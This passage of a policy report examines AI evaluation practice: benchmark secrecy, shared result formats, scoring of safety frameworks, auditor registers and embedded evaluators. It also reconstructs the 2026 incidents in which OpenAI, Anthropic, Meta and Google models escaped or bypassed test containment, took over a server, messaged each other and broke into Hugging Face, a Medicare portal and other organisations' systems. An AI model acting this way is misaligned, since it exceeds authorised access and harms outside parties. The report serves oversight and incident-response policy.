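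It is better to publish a test's questions when other people need to learn and criticise the method, and to hide them when customers or regulators will use the scores to compare rival products. It would help if the body that keeps hidden questions let an independent expert audit a sample. A split test such as AILuminate also lets people compare scores on the practice and hidden prompts. Another option is to keep replacing the questions, as the LiveBench benchmark does, but someone then has to pay for new ones indefinitely.

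### Singapore's testing toolkits

Singapore's government has concentrated on tools that companies can run themselves. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, which combines technical tests of an AI system with questions about how the company manages it. For example, a company might test whether its system treats different groups fairly and document who is responsible for overseeing it. AI Verify does not certify that a system is safe.

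Project Moonshot followed in 2024 and focuses on language models, combining benchmarks with red-teaming tools. Both toolkits are open source, and a company can use them without giving its model or data to the government. This makes them easier to adopt than a test run by an outside body, but outsiders then have to rely on the company's account of what it tested and found.

Singapore used Moonshot to run the main tests on leaks and fraud in the international network's test of agents, which is some evidence that the software is useful for serious work. However, Singapore also built Moonshot, so this does not show that companies use it in the same way. The AI Verify Foundation, which maintains both toolkits, has also worked with MLCommons on AILuminate, so it has evidently been able to work with both open tools and hidden questions.

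### A common format for results

Common software helps only if people agree to use it, but there are more than two dozen programs for running benchmarks, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. The EvalEval coalition, an international group of researchers, lets testers keep their own software and instead standardises how they record results.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the record matters. Testers have reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on the same test of general knowledge because they ran the test with different software. A reader who saw only one of these scores could badly misjudge the model.

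Each record in the coalition's format lists who ran the test, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings they used, and how to interpret the score. For example, it specifies whether a higher score is better, as for correct answers, or worse, as for toxic ones. Testers can also include the model's answer to every question. The coalition provides software that converts logs from Inspect and two other widely used programs into this format.

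Nobody can alter a record once the coalition's repository accepts it. Contributors handle errors by publishing visible corrections or retractions, and the repository keeps conflicting results side by side. By May 2026, it held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. IBM Research reports an estimate that reproducing them would cost up to $370,000.

The coalition accepts incomplete records, and a stricter rule would have excluded nearly everything. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 100,000 results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none. Some developers may have published settings in documents that the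 coalition's tools did not capture, but readers can't repeat those tests from the repository alone.

For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so most scores had no second result to check them against. Where several organisations had used the same measure, their scores differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold in about half the cases. That share probably overstates how often scores in general are wrong, because people may be more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the first result.

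The governments and companies that signed the Paris declaration could use this format for their planned repository instead of designing another. They would need to require more complete records than the coalition does, at least for tests run after the repository opens.

### What benchmark developers know about their users

For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks for about an hour each between November 2025 and January 2026. Four of the developers worked in industry and one at a university, and their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity.

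The participants hoped that safety benchmarks would measure progress, allow comparisons between companies and help hold developers accountable. But they often did not know whether anyone used the ones they had made. One participant had posted a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether other developers had adopted it. He had planned to keep improving it but lost the incentive.

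Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He expected published questions to end up in training data and estimated an "expiration date" for each dataset. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and did not plan to, mostly because of the cost or the lack of reward.

The industry participants used internal red-teaming, product usage records and user feedback to make their own safety decisions, rather than relying on published benchmarks. These methods can adapt quickly when a product or its users change. Li and colleagues add that companies rarely share their internal tests or let outsiders examine them, drawing partly on a 2025 study of benchmark users by Hardy and colleagues.

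The study had only five participants, recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media, so it cannot show how common these experiences are. The finding about feedback is more convincing because the participants knew firsthand what they had and hadn't heard from users. The finding about internal tests needs a larger sample, preferably including safety staff from several frontier developers.

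Li and colleagues suggest that an organisation such as NIST could collect information about how people use benchmarks and pass it on to the benchmarks' developers. This would give developers of good benchmarks a reason to maintain them, and might persuade developers of unused ones to work on something else.

### What usage data can show

Companies can adopt shared software without adopting shared tests. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months, then abandoned its own framework and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. Replacing working software takes effort, so this is strong evidence of the second level, use of the shared material, but it does not show that Apollo uses anyone else's test questions.

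Most claims about adoption are less specific. Hamel.dev's *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, a set of notes on a talk by one of Inspect's developers, lists Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the tool's users but does not explain what they use it for. Ecosyste.ms' *Inspect* records 1,281 stars (roughly, bookmarks) and 286 forks (copies that people may never run) on GitHub, which hosts the code.

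| Evidence | What it can show | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Star or download | Someone took an interest in the software or obtained a copy | First |
| Citation | An author knows about the test | First, or second if the author reports running it |
| Published score | Someone ran the test on a named model | Second |
| Full log, with the model's release date | How and when someone ran the test, and on which version of the model | Third, if the run followed the test's instructions |

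Download counts are particularly hard to interpret because automated systems may fetch the same package every time they rebuild a program, so one team that rebuilds often can produce more downloads than a hundred evaluators. Citations can also mislead, since a paper may cite a benchmark only to criticise it.

A log can show much more than a score. UK AISI's tutorial recommends running only 50 questions while developing a test. A company that stopped there could publish a score without having used the test as intended. The log would show how many questions the company ran, which version of the task it used and how it graded the answers. Comparing the log with the model's release date would also show whether the company ran the test early enough to matter.

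Inspect Evals already receives some logs. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, accepts code changes only from approved contributors, and others who find a fault are asked to upload logs that demonstrate it. These logs record real runs, but mostly ones that went wrong, so they don't represent ordinary use well.

Companies could publish a short summary of each test run, listing the versions of the test and the model, the share of questions used, the number of attempts and the date. The summary would contain no questions or answers, so companies could publish it even for tests whose questions are kept secret. Benchmark makers would learn who uses their benchmarks, and regulators could distinguish a full test from a quick trial.

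## Public reporting of practices and registers of auditors

Even a short public summary of each test run would give outsiders more information than most developers now report. Developers mostly provide general descriptions of how they test models and manage risks, sometimes voluntarily and sometimes because the law requires it. Readers usually have to trust these descriptions. California has therefore passed laws on who may check developers' work, and Anthropic and OpenAI have let a few outside evaluators into their offices.

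### Reports to the OECD and the European Union

In 2023, the G7 group of wealthy democracies agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, through talks known as the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, launched a questionnaire on how organisations apply the code. Its seven subjects include how an organisation identifies and evaluates risks, secures its models, handles incidents and helps people recognise AI-generated content. Twenty organisations filed reports in the first round that April.

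The OECD publishes companies' answers but does not audit them. A company can write that it red-teams every model before release, but readers cannot tell how thorough the testing is. The reports are probably more useful to a developer looking for ideas than to a regulator who doubts a company's claims.

The European Union's system has the force of law. The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, and it presumes such risks when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. These companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing severe risks. The Code's safety chapter also requires a report on each model before release, including the model's evaluations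 and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories have to publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards if published.

These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Misleading the AI Office is therefore much riskier for a company than misleading the OECD. But if the AI Office privately told a company to redo its evaluations, outsiders might never find out.

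### Scoring safety frameworks

Many of these frameworks are public, so outsiders can compare them. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues of the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. They gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

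Some criteria count for more than others, and the weights can decide the ranking. Suppose there were only two criteria, a written limit on acceptable risk with a weight of 3 and a senior risk officer with a weight of 1. A company that scored 80% on the first and 0% on the second would get (3 × 80 + 1 × 0) / 4, or 60%. A company with the opposite scores would get 20%. Swapping the weights would reverse their ranking. Reading much into a small difference between two totals would be unwise.

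The main result does not depend on small differences. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%.

The gap between ordinary and best practice was widest in governance, where the imaginary company would score 75% and the median was 20%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development.

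The comparison with the best of the 12 largely avoids the objection that it is unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of nuclear power, since at least one AI company has already made each of those commitments. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage.

Such a score shows what a company has promised, and repeating the exercise can show whether the company has weakened those promises. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened theirs without a clear justification. But the score is the same whether a company follows its framework, tests its models more thoroughly than the framework requires, or ignores it altogether. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

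Reviewing a developer's risk report comes closer to assessing what the developer does than scoring its framework. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026), a non-profit evaluator, reviewed the section on AI research and development in the February 2026 risk report from Anthropic, the company with the highest-scoring framework. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey on the use of its model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions.

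The law may also affect how precisely companies word their commitments. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company's lawyers might well respond by making its commitments vaguer, because a commitment to "consider" a measure is hard to violate. Public scores reward specific commitments, but they probably influence companies less than fines do.

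### Reproducible safety claims

METR could criticise Anthropic's survey because it could see how the argument worked, but outsiders often can't see this. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most consequential claims about AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. They cite a 2025 transparency index in which companies scored 40 out of 100 on average and no major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

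They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to set three tiers of disclosure. For example, a paper might report that a red team got no significant help from a model in making biological weapons, and conclude that the model is safe to release. In the first tier, the researchers publish the prompts, code and scoring rules so that anyone can repeat the test. In the second, used when publication would be dangerous, they show the material to a confidential panel or approved auditors. If even that is impossible, the paper falls into the third tier, where it may mention the exercise but may not use the result to argue that the model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

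The rule for the third tier is the best part of the proposal. It lets anyone keep a dangerous test secret if they claim less as a result. But NeurIPS could apply the rule only to papers submitted to it, and developers usually justify releases in their own documents. The AI Office could ask for something similar in the reports it receives. Under the AI Act, companies are already expected to evaluate models with standardised protocols, although the institutes' joint tests suggest that good protocols for agents are still scarce.

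### Registers of auditors

The second tier needs auditors whom both companies and the public trust. A register can help by setting entry rules, recording conflicts of interest and removing auditors who do poor work. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which establishes a framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic had supported both bills since August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them, according to CNBC (2026).

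In June 2025, Fathom, a policy non-profit, proposed that governments license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that evaluators who depended on large developers for revenue might start "rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing reduces this danger only if the government is prepared to withdraw licences. If developers can choose among several IVOs, each IVO still has a reason to be a little more lenient than its competitors.

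In July, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill with IVOs as a key provision. Fathom helped draft the bill, which has not become law, and OpenAI supports the IVO provision.

Anthropic has written a rival proposal, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes as an early, private draft that the company has shared with members of Congress. Outside evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and regularly review the largest developers and their models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have 72 hours to report it to the department.

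The department's power to act on such a report would be narrow. It could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. An evaluator's finding that a company routinely skipped its own tests might not meet this standard. Anthropic's draft federal bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, which could include parts of the California system that Anthropic supported in August.

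Readers cannot tell from a name on a register how much the auditor was able to check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance to solve this problem. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and assess the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

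They also want an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the non-profit board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Some of them work for organisations that might win such auditing work, including METR and Apollo Research, but that does not make the proposal bad. Final government approval of the standards would be an important safeguard. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would also certify auditors, which could give Google, OpenAI and Anthropic a say in which auditors are qualified to examine them.

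### Evaluators inside the companies

Without waiting for a register of auditors, Dario Amodei promised in his essay of 12 September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with this access could see far more than they would by prompting a finished model. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* explains that they would observe models during training, talk to staff and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.

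The White House accord of 29 September commits companies to less. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary accord, which includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. A company could keep that pledge without giving the auditor or evaluator the level of access an employee has.

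Anthropic's most developed arrangement is with METR. By 15 October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

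Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, on red-teaming and tests of safeguards.

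OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines OpenAI's description of the work with accounts from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Task | Scope or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
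| METR | Look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed | One very large training run at first; a second assessment still under discussion |
| Transluce | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

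The four assessors will see source code, training data and unreleased models that outsiders rarely see. But thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that none of them is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR will also do less than it proposed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had envisaged a broader survey of misaligned behaviour.

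### Pay and independence

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic said it does this because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake has a strong reason to keep the relationship going, even if nobody asks it to soften a finding.

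On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence should mean. They said frontier companies should not own or govern evaluators, evaluators should have no other significant business with these companies, and payment should not depend on the findings. The letter does not rule out all payment by developers. Accenture may find the second condition the hardest to meet, because its business is helping companies use AI and it also plans to evaluate other developers.

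METR takes no money from AI companies and is funding its own work at Anthropic. It announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so it could not do this work for every developer.

METR still faces criticism despite its financial independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field where developers employ many of the people who understand the models. Brundage and colleagues recommend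 disclosing financial relationships and setting cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. OpenAI's new protocols cover both conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire is said to have declined. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make models safer, but the public should not give it the same weight as an independent audit.

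### Talking to staff and publishing what they say

A few days before Anthropic described METR's access, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Their concern is reasonable because details of how a developer trains a model can be valuable to a competitor as well as relevant to the model's risks. METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

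Apollo's terms at OpenAI meet part of this proposal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. The rule for conversations with staff is stricter. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that it declined, so readers will know that something is missing but not what. This protects OpenAI against mistaken or malicious gossip, but also gives it a good deal of control over evidence that exists only in employees' memories.

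If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, one of the assessors, Apollo must tell the company before any substantive conversation, according to an NPR report carried by HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, added that no assessor has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and can set different terms for each of them.

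OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. No standard exists, but that does not explain why the programme falls short of Altman's own description. He had promised assessors the access an employee has, and most employees can talk to a colleague without first telling the company.

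Some weeks before the announcement, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said that close work with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety efforts.

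Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissals without seeing what the three employees shared. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, an employee who now notices a problem may hesitate to tell an assessor. OpenAI could reduce that hesitation by letting assessors interview employees privately and by stating in writing what employees may tell assessors without permission.

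## The testing incidents of 2026 and who was told

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the computer systems of organisations that had no part in testing them. All four developers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum and could have learned from each other's mistakes, so the incidents were an unplanned test of how developers and governments warn one another.

Most of the break-ins happened during capture-the-flag tests of hacking ability. Developers switch off some of a model's safeguards for these tests and rely on the test environment to keep it away from real systems. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped such an environment and reached Hugging Face. At Irregular, a security company that runs tests for several developers, the models didn't need to escape because someone had left the internet connection open by mistake.

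In the Australian incident, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal evaluation when it got past the blocks on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

| Incident (2026) | When it happened | When the developer knew | How the affected party learned | How other developers learned | How governments learned | How the public learned |
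|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Detected the attack itself; heard of OpenAI's role from OpenAI, 20 July | OpenAI's public notice, 21 July, if not earlier | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | OpenAI's email, 10 September | Unknown | The same email; the prime minister's office heard nine days later | Australia's prime minister, late September |
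| OpenAI: Irregular's tests | Unknown | 29 July, from Irregular | By 4 August; source unclear | OpenAI's public notice, 4 August, if not earlier | Unknown | OpenAI, 4 August |
| Anthropic: Irregular's tests | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, from 27 July | Anthropic's public notice, 30 July, if not earlier | Unknown | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Meta: Irregular's tests | Unknown | Late July, from Irregular | Unknown | Press reports, by 5 August, if not earlier | Unknown | The Information; Meta confirmed it on 5 August |
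| Google: Irregular's tests | May | Late July, from Irregular | Google says it made sure they knew; date unknown | Press reports, 18 September, if not earlier | Google; date unknown | The Wall Street Journal; Google confirmed it on 18 September |

The developers may also have warned each other privately, so a gap in the table does not mean that nobody passed on a warning.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

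Hugging Face announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's security staff found Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had stored. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had, since both companies had been investigating the same attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

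OpenAI told the public a day later, but it had been much slower to recognise that there was anything to share. According to its technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and getting internet access they should not have had. An alert on 27 June led staff to one of the cyber tests, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server, and they took the server offline. Cyber tests resumed two days later.

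OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. OpenAI could hardly have used an exchange between companies to pass on a warning it had not yet recognised. It did tell JFrog, which makes the server's software, on 6 July about the flaw the agents had used. Reporting software flaws to the maker is a long-established practice in computer security, but OpenAI apparently had no equally settled routine for reporting what its models had done.

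### One contractor and four developers

OpenAI's public notice led Anthropic to begin reviewing its own cyber tests on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped running them the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found six in which models had entered the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

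All six runs involved Irregular, a Tel Aviv company formerly known as Pattern Labs. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI that its models had been involved in a similar incident. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports Irregular's statement that the four developers' cases were part of the same issue and that it had informed the relevant companies in late July.

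One client's discovery therefore probably led to a warning for the others. Anthropic says neither company knew about the open connection before its review, and the notice to OpenAI followed within two days. OpenAI (2026) also wrote on 4 August that Irregular had communicated about related incidents at other laboratories. But Irregular has not publicly explained what prompted each notice, or whether it told Meta and Google that other clients had the same problem.

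There is no public sign that the Forum's exchange played a part. The exchange covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The attack on Hugging Face plausibly fits the last category, but the open connection at a contractor does not fit neatly into any of them. The members may have discussed both in private. One developer's public announcement led a competitor to search its own records, and the search uncovered a fault at a supplier they shared.

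### Why a shared supplier matters

When developers share one contractor's test environment, a failure of some kind becomes less likely, but a failure that affects all of them becomes much more likely. Suppose four developers each run their own environment, and each independently has a 5% chance of leaving it open to the internet. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 19%, and the chance that all four do is about 1 in 160,000. If they all use one contractor's environment, and the contractor has the same 5% chance of leaving it open, both figures are 5%.

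The clients probably shared a test scenario as well as the environment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each described a test in which the fictional target had the same name as a real company or website. A poor choice of name by one contractor could therefore lead several companies' models to target a real organisation.

A contractor with several clients is well placed to notice a pattern and can fix a fault for all of them at once. Irregular did not notice the pattern here, even though Anthropic's earliest incidents were in April and Google's in May. When a developer hires a specialist, each can easily assume that the other has done the checking. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access, and accepted that both companies could have checked the connection and read the logs more thoroughly.

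Irregular published an account of its investigation in August. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the account left out the total number of incidents, the dates of the corrective measures, and whether the affected outsiders had been notified. Irregular argued that the cases were not materially separate because they came from a single test scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one.

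The count matters because Irregular may be the only organisation that could give it. Each developer knows about its own cases, and an outsider who adds up their announcements will miss any cases the developers haven't disclosed.

UK AISI gave a fuller account of its own incident that summer. It had deliberately allowed models to use the internet during a cyber test, and on 28 July it detected that some had gone beyond what it had authorised. It stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August and the public the next day. Six days is a long time for a developer not to be told if it is running similar tests elsewhere. The institute's report identified 19 unauthorised actions, two by an OpenAI model and the rest by models from Anthropic, and gave the times they were detected. The institute found no resulting harm, notified the people and platforms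 affected, and committed to an independent review.

### Google's seven weeks of silence

Google was the last of the four to comment publicly, seven weeks after it heard from Irregular. It had judged that the break-ins did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google made this judgment because it thought its safety checks had worked as intended, since the model stopped by itself in all three cases.

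That is a fair point about the model, but the test environment was still at fault for letting Gemini into three companies' systems. Earlier disclosure might not have helped other developers much, since three of them had already described the same fault by 5 August, but it would have told everyone else how far one contractor's mistake had spread. Google notified authorities but has not said which ones or when, so it is unclear whether any government knew the full extent of the problem in August.

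### The warning to Australia

The Medicare incident was less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records. But the warning went badly wrong, and emails released by the Australian parliament show what delayed it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the emails in order.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident, which it did through a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. It then took at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It emailed the warning at 2.42am on 10 September to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's security team did not see it until the following afternoon. It took nine days from the email for the prime minister's office, the national cyber security officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute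 to all hear about the incident.

OpenAI said it had spent the time after the discovery "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But OpenAI could have sent a short preliminary warning and provided details later, much as it did with Hugging Face in July.

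OpenAI is harder to blame for the government's own delay, although choosing a better recipient would have shortened it. Australia belongs to the international network of AI institutes, so its AI Safety Institute would have been an obvious place to send a copy. But the network's published work is about testing methods, and a company with an urgent warning needs a named contact who will read it that day.

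### Changes to testing

The four developers' tests have become stricter, at least in theory. Irregular cut off internet access for the models it tests and does not plan to restore it until it has a new way to contain them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular is also writing a paper on good practice, and OpenAI plans to contribute. UK AISI changed its test procedures.

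Anthropic has published the most detail. It paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and had resumed them by 31 August. That day, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out rules for every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and the tester should verify this before each evaluation. The tester should also confirm that the task is solvable, because a model that cannot reach its target may look for another. The instructions should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that there is none. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the model goes beyond its permitted scope.

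These rules respond directly to what went wrong at Irregular, and Anthropic says it follows them itself. The review and the rules reach the fourth level of evidence, a changed safeguard, because Anthropic has given dates and said that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its search. Anthropic has asked the outside testers to commit to the rules but has not said how it will check that they comply.

On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, set up clearer procedures for notifying others about incidents, and bring together AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers. At that point it had not yet told the Australian government about the Medicare incident, which it documented internally by 12 August, so it handled its first chance to apply better procedures poorly.

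OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to examine how its models had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. The two organisations published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Anthropic was planning a similar review, in which METR would have access to all the transcripts. OpenAI described the work by METR and Redwood as an assessment of the models' behaviour, which is a separate question from when a company should have warned others. Evaluators embedded in a company might be able to address both questions, if their terms let them see how the company handles alerts.

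### Australia's Rapid Review and near misses

The Australian government responded to the Medicare incident with a Rapid Review, led by the prime minister's department. It released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, the government will consider requiring developers to report, within a fixed time, misbehaving models and cyber incidents caused by AI agents. Also on 10 November, the government announced plans for a regulator that could enforce rapid notification with significant penalties. It has not yet defined a reportable incident or set a deadline.

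The Review also recommends exploring legal protection for companies that report incidents, vulnerabilities and near misses. Under a "limited use" rule, the government could use these reports to fix problems but could use them against the company only in restricted circumstances. This would encourage companies to report early, but it could also help a careless company avoid punishment. The law would therefore need to let regulators act on evidence they obtain in other ways.

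Near-miss reporting is the most promising part of the proposal. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal server. If a law had required it to report serious near misses within three days, its report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI might not have thought the event reportable, and a regulator might not have acted in time. But writing the report would have forced someone to ask what the agents had been doing, which OpenAI's incident leaders did not yet understand.

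OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report break-ins by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Such a law would also apply to rivals that might not otherwise report break-ins.

### What an incident registry would add

Reports to one government would not necessarily reach other governments or developers. A registry of incidents could pass them on, but it would need to collect more than published news. The OECD already runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its partly machine-written entry on the tests at Irregular, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (10 August 2026), names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but not Google, which had known about its own case for about ten days and had not announced it.

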